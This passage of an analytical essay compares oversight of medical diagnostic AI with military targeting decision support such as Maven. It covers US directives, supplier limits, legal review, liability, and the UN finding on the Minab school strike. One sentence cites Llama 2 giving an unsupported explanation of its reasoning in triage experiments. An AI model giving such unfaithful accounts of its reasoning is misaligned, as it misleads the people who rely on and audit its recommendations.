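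*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), President Trump's directive of 5 June 2026, calls for the most advanced models to be available "without delay" and for "rigorous" testing. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard test methods, and also called for a test range for national security AI if Congress funds it. The methods will become public only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never know which tests a targeting tool has to pass.

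*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog. Officials acknowledged that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow its own guidelines. The projects surveyed included target recognition. Incomplete adherence does not prove that any of these systems is unsafe, but decision support has few other safeguards.

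### Whether a recommendation counts as a weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, although American policy requires a similar legal review of new weapons. Autonomous weapons clearly need such a review. Blanchard and Bruun consider it less clear whether decision-support systems do, particularly components such as critical software, and note that states have not addressed the question systematically.

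The dispute is about what counts as a "means" or "method" of warfare. The ICRC argues that software built into a weapon is part of the means, and that software which influences how forces use weapons is part of the method. On that reading, Maven would need a review because it ranks targets and matches them with bombs. A sceptic could reply that a weather forecast also influences how forces use weapons. A review would also be difficult in practice, because weapons reviews traditionally examine properties of the weapon, such as whether it can be aimed at a specific target. A ranked list has no such fixed properties, since tomorrow's list may rest on different data.

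The ICRC has made recommendations that partly address this difficulty. It advises reviewers to take automation bias into account and to repeat the review whenever the software gets a new use or a change alters its function. It also recommends that tests include realistic civilian behaviour and enemy deception, that users be able to see the limits of those tests, and that developers design the display so users can tell how current the underlying data are. A reviewer applying that last recommendation would have asked whether an officer looking at the Minab entry could see how old it was.

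The closest American equivalent to a clearance rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. It requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. As Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action for a commander.

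Even for weapons, the review has seldom applied or has been easy to avoid. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson saying in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one. Officials later indicated reviews had begun, but would not discuss particular systems. According to Breaking Defense, the deputy secretary can waive most of the process "in cases of urgent military need". A legislative text from the U.S. Congress, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, sets out a duty to give notice of such waivers.

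The directive is also weaker than its defenders suggest. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that the Arms Control Association's article describes as lacking a clear definition. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the 2023 revision that the directive did not require a human operator in the loop, although a defence official in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* maintains that under the directive there has always been one. British policy asks for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. Both standards are loose enough that an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name could claim to meet them.

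NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, or by early September, but no version newer than January 2023 seems to be public. Tan argues that the update should tighten the definitions and leave the rest largely alone. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the directive treat software that selects targets and directs weapons as a weapon system in its own right. The proposed definition covers software that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator", so a system that only makes recommendations might fall outside it. The article also says that the directive should cover any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That could easily include Maven, the main American targeting platform, so the wording of the update could determine whether Maven needs a senior review.

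Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the West Point experiment, worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official. He told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That trust is reasonable for a missile that could hit the side that fired it, but less so for a target list, because errors in the list mostly kill other people.

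The table compares the two routes in the United States.

| Question | Diagnostic software | Targeting decision support |
|---|---|---|
| Who must show that it works? | The maker | The supplier, then the military's own testers |
| What must they show? | Safety and effectiveness for a stated use, or equivalence to a product on sale | That it meets the contract and internal policy |
| To whom? | The FDA, which does not use the product | The department that buys and uses it |
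| On what data? | Cases with a confirmed diagnosis, summarised in public | Exercises, stored images and data from operations, mostly secret |
| What happens after a major change? | A new clearance, or a plan approved in advance | Internal retesting |
| Who can halt its use? | The FDA, the maker, a hospital | Commanders, the defense secretary, the president, or Congress through law and funding |

The software that the Cures Act exempts is closer to the right-hand column, since a hospital may be the only institution that tests it. Both exemptions assume that software needs less scrutiny when a person makes the decision. But medical software loses its exemption if it analyses images, which is what Maven's models do.

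### Conditions set by suppliers

A company that provides a model can impose its own limits. Anthropic's contract terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to kill without a person's decision, and that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that existing law was not written to cover. The Pentagon answered that the law and the chain of command already limit what the military may do, and that a private company should not have a veto over lawful operations. It also feared depending on a tool that its supplier could withdraw during a war. Outside the administration, *Defining Autonomy* argues that the government should own the software that directs its weapons, partly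 to insulate it from the decisions of chief executives.

At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California provisionally blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington let a related designation under a different law stand while it considered the case.

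The June memorandum has since made the Pentagon's position general policy, without naming any company. It requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but can grant exceptions of up to a year.

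If ScreenPoint found that an update had made Transpara miss tumours, it could withdraw the product the same day. A military supplier that found its model confusing clinics with depots could only warn the Pentagon, because it cannot switch the model off. The military has a good reason for this restriction, since a remote switch could leave troops without the system under fire, and an enemy might find a way to use the switch. But the restriction also removes one of the few parties outside the chain of command that could stop a faulty system.

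The limits in dispute would have done little to protect people on a target list. Anthropic objected to weapons that act without a person, but not to software that advises a person, such as Maven. Its two conditions would not have kept a school off the list if an officer approved the strike.

### Proposals and the cost of delay

Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. Before lifting it, states would have to use only reliable and lawfully gathered data, keep the pace slow enough for users to handle mentally, and make the systems predictable, explainable and traceable. Withdrawing a system after it fails does not help the people it has already harmed, yet the organisation argues that militaries are adopting these systems faster than they can test them, that simulations reveal only some of the ways a system fails, and that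 testing on data from one war may not show how a system will perform in the next.

A moratorium would send staff back to the older methods that led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It might also stop staff from using software that can detect a playground on a supposed naval base, depending on how states interpret the word "basis".

A narrower idea is to suspend a system only after something has gone badly wrong. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson borrows the "error budget" of software engineers, who halt new releases when a service fails more often than agreed. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger the system's suspension in comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation of the system's role. After Minab, the rule might have suspended Maven's recommendations for fixed sites with old records while letting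 officers keep using Maven against missile launchers.

Hudson's rule would need someone other than the commander to judge the evidence, because a commander could most easily keep the software running by not looking for bodies. An enemy could also invent civilian deaths to get a useful system switched off. The review of the data is the more valuable half of the proposal, because pausing Maven would not have protected the school if planners had kept working from the same database by hand.

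Rosen and Anderson-Samways would act earlier, when systems are bought. They propose Pentagon-wide acquisition standards for resisting manipulation and following commanders' intent, and more money for testing in realistic simulations. They would also make legal review mandatory. Suppliers might have to provide a readable and faithful record of the model's reasoning and declare where it cannot be interpreted. Making that record faithful would be difficult, as Llama 2's unsupported explanation in the triage experiments showed.

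Two defence bills in Congress, both still drafts in summer 2026, address parts of this. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version, completed in June, would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses that would be roughly comparable to the FDA's reports. The test office would have to establish that systems work "against adaptive adversaries", though it would have a third of its former budget if the Pentagon's request passes. The House committee's version covers decision support more directly. According to Hudson, it would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that materially influences target development, the choice of weapons or recommendations to attack.

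National rules bind only one side of a war. Blanchard and Bruun set out three international routes:

- States could add decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons. That would draw on a decade of expertise, but those talks avoid focusing on any particular technology, and the added subject could be either too narrow or too large for them.
- They could open a separate process. It could cover the whole range of uses and learn from fields such as healthcare, at the cost of time, money and possibly contradictory rules.
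- They could take no specific approach and rely on general commitments about military AI. This is flexible, but unlikely to produce detailed safeguards.

Blanchard and Bruun think any of the three forums is defensible and recommend that states consider the separate process. An agreement on testing would be hard to verify whichever one produced it, because no army wants to show an opponent where its software fails.

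Military advocates of speed argue that caution also harms people. *Defining Autonomy* warns that "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already fielding autonomous systems and learning from each engagement. A tool that finds a rocket launcher a day sooner may save everyone within the launcher's range. Senator Mike Rounds says in NOTUS that new technology can make a policy obsolete within six months.

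A simple model shows when this argument holds. Let p be the probability that a tool is good. A good tool saves S lives a month and a bad one costs H. Suppose the war lasts T months, a test takes d months and always gives the right answer, and nobody would discover a bad tool without it. Using the tool at once saves T × (pS − (1 − p)H) lives on average. Testing first saves (T − d) × pS. Testing is better when

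d / T < (1 − p)H / (pS)

If the tool has an 80% chance of being good, S and H are both 10, and the war lasts a year, a test is worth the wait if it takes less than three months. With a 95% chance, the limit falls to about 19 days. Advocates of speed are right about tools that are almost certainly good, but they can't assume this of a targeting tool with no published error rate. An army that gives civilian deaths less than full weight will also set H too low.

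The model also covers only the period after a war has begun. Maven was in use for years before the Iran campaign, and checking its records against recent images during those years would not have delayed any strikes.

Medicine has a faster way to clear treatments in an emergency. In March 2020 the FDA authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some hospital patients with COVID-19. It withdrew the authorisation in June, when evidence showed the drug was unlikely to work. An army could similarly approve a tool for one kind of target and a fixed period, and decide in advance what result would end its use. It would then have to collect the evidence during the war, as hospitals did during the pandemic.

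## Who answers for a wrong recommendation

A woman whose cancer was missed can sue her doctor, her hospital and sometimes the software's maker. The families of the children killed in the Minab strike will struggle to find a court that will hear them, although a United Nations mission has found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Nobody can sue or punish the software itself, so any legal responsibility has to fall on the people and institutions behind it.

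### After a wrong diagnosis

Suppose a woman finds a lump nine months after a radiologist read her mammogram as clear, and a second radiologist sees a faint mass on the old image. To win damages in an American court, she generally has to prove that the first radiologist fell below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent colleague would have done in the same situation. She also has to prove that the mistake made her worse off. The second can be harder to prove, because some tumours would have needed the same treatment nine months earlier.

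A radiologist can't avoid answering for a missed diagnosis by blaming the software, which the FDA cleared only as an aid, but the software's output can become evidence. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a patient's suit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. Among those who read about the bleed, 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had found it. Jurors who also learned how often the AI was wrong tended to be more lenient.

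Jurors see an unusual sample of cases. If one AI flag in 20 is correct, a radiologist who dismissed 100 flags would be right 95 times, but only the other five could lead to a lawsuit over a missed cancer. A radiologist who fears such a lawsuit will call back more healthy women.

Doctors who follow an AI's advice may have some protection from liability. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had 2,000 American adults judge a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants thought accepting the advice was more reasonable than rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, they did not think rejecting the advice was more reasonable than accepting it. Price, Gerke and Cohen were less optimistic for doctors in a 2019 legal analysis, where they expected the law to protect those who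 provide standard care, even if the AI was right to recommend something else.

Both experiments used short written cases, without expert witnesses or deliberation. Real courts have settled very little. In 2024, Mello and Guha reviewed more than 800 American cases involving software and found few decisions about injuries from AI in healthcare. It remains unclear when a competent radiologist must use AI, or how much weight a jury should give a score that nobody can explain.

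The woman may also have a claim against the hospital. Hospitals are liable for their employees' negligence, but this claim is harder to make if the radiologist is an independent contractor, as many in the United States are. The hospital may also be liable for its own negligence if it chose a tool carelessly, ignored signs that the tool no longer worked, or left staff no time to check its output.

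The maker is usually harder to hold liable. American courts have not agreed on whether software is a "product" under the rules that make manufacturers liable for defects. The maker can also argue that it instructed doctors not to rely on the software alone, and its contract may require the hospital to cover any damages. The Supreme Court has ruled that FDA premarket approval shields a device's maker from many claims under state law, but the 510(k) route, which most AI devices take, gives much less protection.

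A new European product liability directive treats software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Under the directive, courts can order a maker to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes this excessively difficult for the patient to prove. The European Commission has withdrawn a companion proposal on negligence involving AI, so national rules will continue to govern claims against doctors.

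American patients have a legal right to a copy of their medical records, normally within 30 days. The copy will include the images, but it may not include the software's score if the hospital didn't store it. Courts have ordered some hospitals to hand over audit trails, which show who opened a record and when. But most injured patients never file a claim. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined hospital records in New York from 1984, found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence had done so.

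### After a wrong strike

Under the Fourth Hague Convention of 1907, which binds the United States, a warring state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation if they violate the laws of war. This applies even if no one has identified the guilty officer, and even if software proposed the target.

The state can break the law by attacking a civilian building, and separately by failing to take feasible precautions. What is feasible depends on time and resources. A ship's crew with a minute to identify an aircraft can check very little, but a staff that lists a building weeks before a war has time to look at a recent image. According to the March analysis in Just Security, a strike based on such old data is hard to reconcile with doing "everything feasible", because the building did not move and its conversion was visible from space.

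Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake about a target violates the law. On one view, a strike on a school is a violation whatever the attacker believed. The United States considers the duty to attack only military targets met if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed that the target was military. Even on the American view, it is hard to call a belief reasonable if nobody took an easy opportunity to check it.

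Criminal responsibility falls on individuals and depends on their state of mind. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, while negligence means overlooking a risk that a careful person would have noticed. The table shows how much the required state of mind varies.

| Charge | Who answers | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to take feasible precautions | The state | No particular one; the test is what was feasible |
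| Intentionally attacking civilians or civilian objects, under the Rome Statute | An individual | Intent and knowledge |
| Launching an indiscriminate attack, as the UN mission applied it | An individual | At least recklessness |
| Command responsibility | A military commander | Knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them |
| Dereliction of duty, under US military law | A member of the armed forces | Negligence is enough |

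Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court. Under the statute, an honest mistake can be a defence even if it was unreasonable, because someone who believes that a school is a naval base does not intend to attack a school. That belief is a weaker defence to a charge of recklessness if the person realised it might well be wrong.

In practice, such mistakes have led to administrative penalties at most. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others over the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. *“Mistakes” in War* reports that US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 staff and patients. The military disciplined 16 people and charged nobody with a crime. The paper proposes making recklessness a basis for legal responsibility.

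### The UN finding on Minab

The UN Human Rights Council created the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran (IIFFM) in 2022 to investigate Iran's crackdown on protesters, and later widened its work. The mission's report of 14 September 2026 covers Iran's repression and two US strikes on the first day of the war. One of those strikes was the attack on the school, in which the mission counted 157 deaths.

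The mission's standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe". The International Criminal Court uses the same standard to issue an arrest warrant but requires proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The finding is therefore a reason to investigate and perhaps prosecute, but it does not establish criminal guilt.

The mission interviewed 73 witnesses, examined satellite images, videos and photographs, and consulted experts, according to *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (UN Geneva, 2026), a recording and transcript of the session at which it presented its report. The 73 interviews were for the whole report, including the part on the protests. Iran did not let the investigators into the country. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that they also wrote to Washington three times and got no reply.

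The UN mission found that the school building "was the intended point of impact" (quoted in YAC News, *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab*, 2026). This rules out a stray missile, but it doesn't mean that anyone meant to kill schoolchildren. In the mission's view, the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). The mission concluded that the United States attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" (quoted in a Reuters report in Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). It classified this as the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

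The United States has not answered the finding in detail. American officials maintain that their operations follow the law of armed conflict. In May, Admiral Cooper of Central Command conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile, and in June President Trump said "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. By the time of the UN report, the Pentagon had moved its inquiry to a higher level but had published no findings.

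### Doubts about the war crime

Legal commentators largely agree that the strike broke the law, but they disagree about whether it was also a crime. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the strike a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) addresses accountability, while a separate article covers whether the strike was lawful.

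According to the March analysis in Just Security, a war crimes case would probably fail under the Rome Statute because nobody in the chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. The UN mission used the lower standard of recklessness, which has support in the case law of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* adds that failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, but a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence that the attacker was reckless.

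Some lawyers who are highly critical of the United States still doubt the UN fact-finding mission's reasoning. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) criticizes the mission's analysis, although its writer has no doubt that US forces committed war crimes during the conflict. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

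One difficulty with the mission's classification is that "indiscriminate" usually describes an attack that is not directed at a specific military objective, such as shelling a whole town. The missiles at Minab hit the building officers had aimed at. The classification works only if an attack on a building whose status nobody has confirmed also counts as one without a specific military objective. That can be argued, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of the word.

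A larger difficulty is that the mission attributes awareness to "the US", whereas a criminal court would have to find that a particular person was aware. It could not convict anyone by combining one person's knowledge with another's decision. The analyst who identified the school in 2019 did not order the strike, and the officer who approved the strike may not have known the building was a school.

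The alerts that senior commanders reportedly bypassed are the best evidence of recklessness, because they suggest that people with authority knew their intelligence was old. This weakens the March analysis, which came out four months before the public learned of the alerts. But as far as is known, the alerts called for a new check of old intelligence and did not identify the building as a school. They show awareness of a general risk, but whether commanders were aware of a substantial risk of hitting civilians depends on how many alerts there were, what they covered and what the commanders were told about them.

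According to YAC News's account of the report, the first missile hit the lower floor and the second, a short time later, hit the upper floor, where children had moved. If officers had programmed both missiles in advance, the second is little further evidence of what they knew. If someone saw the effect of the first before releasing the second, the case against that person would be much stronger.

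Iran also had a duty to keep civilians away from military sites as far as feasible. *AI, international law, and the Minab test* argues that converting a building beside a naval base into a school exposed it to danger. This is a fair criticism of Iran, but a defender's failure to protect its civilians does not release the attacker from its duty to verify targets.

The most realistic charge is dereliction of duty, according to the March analysis. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty to check or update the record, knew or should have known about that duty, and neglected it. The charge would not apply to civilian officials or contractors, and a court-martial would need the cooperation of the military, which has kept its inquiry secret.

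### Why the victims can rarely sue

*UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the mission called for full compensation for the victims, but the families have no obvious way to enforce that call. American law lets people sue the federal government for negligence, except when the claim arises in a foreign country or from combat.

Families of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655, which the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, sued the US government and the companies behind the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, ruling that the government's protection from lawsuits over combat also covered the companies. Palantir could probably rely on the same reasoning if anyone sued it over Minab. The owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that US missiles destroyed in 1998 also sued, denying any link to chemical weapons.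 An appeals court declined in 2010 to decide whether they were right, because it considered the attack a political question.

In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the Flight 655 families $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability, to settle a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice. Iran's case relied partly on a 1955 treaty between the two countries, which the United States announced in 2018 that it would leave.

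The Pentagon can also make voluntary payments to civilians it has harmed. Congress has authorised up to $3 million a year for this, but the Pentagon paid nothing in 2020. The payments give recipients no right to see the evidence.

### Why "a human decided" settles so little

A person's approval identifies someone who could have said no, but it doesn't show whether that person had any reason to.

Suppose an officer's screen lists a "naval facility" with coordinates, a high rank and a recommended missile, but none of the doubts that colleagues have recorded elsewhere. An officer's legal responsibility depends on what they could reasonably know. The less the screen shows, the more easily the officer can plead an honest mistake, and the more the responsibility shifts to whoever decided what the screen would show and how much time the officer would have.

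Early official accounts called the Minab strike a human error, but Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, objects that human error can't be neatly separated from software that shapes how people process intelligence. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI could have contributed to the strike without creating the faulty intelligence, by speeding its use in decisions and leaving fewer opportunities to verify it.

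In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the person who takes the blame in such a system a "moral crumple zone". The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the human operator. A radiologist whose hospital expects 60 exams an hour could be in that position, as could a junior targeting officer. In practice, though, a military's secrecy and a defence of good faith may protect the officer as well, so that victims learn that a human was responsible but not who it was.

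### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that nobody is to blame for the harm certain machines do. In a 2004 article that introduced the term "responsibility gap", Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behavior. A machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, so neither would be responsible. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons. He thought it unfair to blame programmers who had warned of the risks, or commanders who could not control the weapon's choices, and pointless to punish the machine. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because in a just war someone must be answerable for each death.

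The usual reply is that designers, buyers and commanders make decisions long before the system recommends anything. They choose the training data, the tests, the threshold and the pace of work. They may be unable to predict a particular error, but they can predict that errors will occur, and sometimes how many. Nobody could have named in advance the people Lavender would wrongly flag, but anyone who approves such a list believing that a tenth of the names are wrong is responsible for accepting those mistakes. Similarly, a company that knowingly sells pills from a batch in which one in ten is contaminated is responsible even if it does not know who will fall ill.

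In medicine, a patient can still be harmed when nobody is at fault. Suppose a delayed diagnosis harms a woman whose tumour was so faint that neither the software nor two careful radiologists could have been expected to see it. The maker had published the software's sensitivity, and the hospital had monitored its performance. Such cases existed long before AI, and they make compensation a separate problem from blame. Sweden, for example, pays for many medical injuries without proof of negligence. A patient with a missed diagnosis has to show only that an experienced specialist would have read the signs differently. The woman with the faint tumour might still get nothing, but many other patients would avoid a lawsuit.

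The gap argument fits Minab poorly, because this kind of error was well known and several people had a chance to prevent it. The table lists them, based on the reports about the strike.

| Who | Reported role | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 | Recorded it in a tool with no link to the target database | Whether the rules required a further report |
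| The agency responsible for the entry | Left it unchanged for about ten years | Which agency it was, and whether it received the note |
| Senior commanders | Bypassed alerts to recheck old intelligence | Whether they knew which sites the alerts covered |
| Officials who cut civilian protection staff | Ended work on updating the no-strike list | Whether the lost staff would have reviewed this site |
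| Maven's designers and buyers | Supplied a system that recommended the site | Whether it showed the record's age or the alert |
| The officer who approved the strike | Accepted the recommendation | What was on the screen, and for how long |

Responsibility is hard to assign because it is spread over many people, each of whom can blame another. The analyst wrote a note, the officer relied on an official database, and the designers did not enter the data. An analysis in Lawfare argues that the inquiry should consider whether the staff cuts played a part. That would bring in political leaders, who were otherwise the least directly involved in the strike. Central Command had warned about the cuts in writing, so these leaders can't easily claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

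Still, people can be responsible for a bad policy without being guilty of a crime, and no one can assess the designers' and buyers' share of responsibility without knowing what the system displayed. In *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), Trumbull cautions that this body of law cannot give the quick clarity people want after an attack that kills civilians. The right-hand column of the table lists most of the missing facts about Minab, and the US military probably has records that would supply many of them.

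### Records that exist and records that people can see

Targeting software could make decisions easier to trace than ever, because a single platform can record every step automatically. When staff worked from spreadsheets, printouts and telephone calls, investigators had to rely largely on people's memories. The table compares the records that hospitals and armed forces could keep, and who can get them.

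| Record | Hospital | Armed force |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | Images and test results in the patient's file | Surveillance images, intercepts and database entries |
| Software output | Score, marks and version, if the hospital saves them | Recommendation, rank and version, if the platform saves them |
| Human review | Signed report and audit trail | Approval, time on screen, alerts shown or dismissed |
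| Outcome | Biopsy, later diagnosis, death certificate | Damage assessment, and sometimes an investigation |
| Who can normally see it | The patient, the hospital, regulators, a court | The military, cleared inspectors, some members of Congress |

Logs are limited evidence, even for investigators who can read them. A log can show that an officer had a file open for 20 seconds, but not whether the officer read the date on the photograph. If a language model wrote the summary, investigators need the exact question, the documents it used and the model version, because asking again may produce a different answer. A log also has to record what the software did not display, such as an alert that never left the source database.

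Armies have good reasons to keep some of this secret, since an enemy who learned what Maven looks for could hide from it. But secrecy also protects people from embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell which reason applies. In the leading American case on state secrets, a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948, and the widows of three civilian engineers on board sued. The government refused to hand over the accident report on grounds of national security, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. Almost half a century later, a daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report, which described poor maintenance and contained little that looked secret.

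An army could disclose more without helping its enemies. It could give the full log to investigators from outside the chain of command, tell the families which checks failed, and publish the rest after a fixed number of years. The Pentagon's inspector general already has the clearance to examine such records. But the office is less independent than its formal status suggests, because President Trump dismissed its head, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general, in January 2025.
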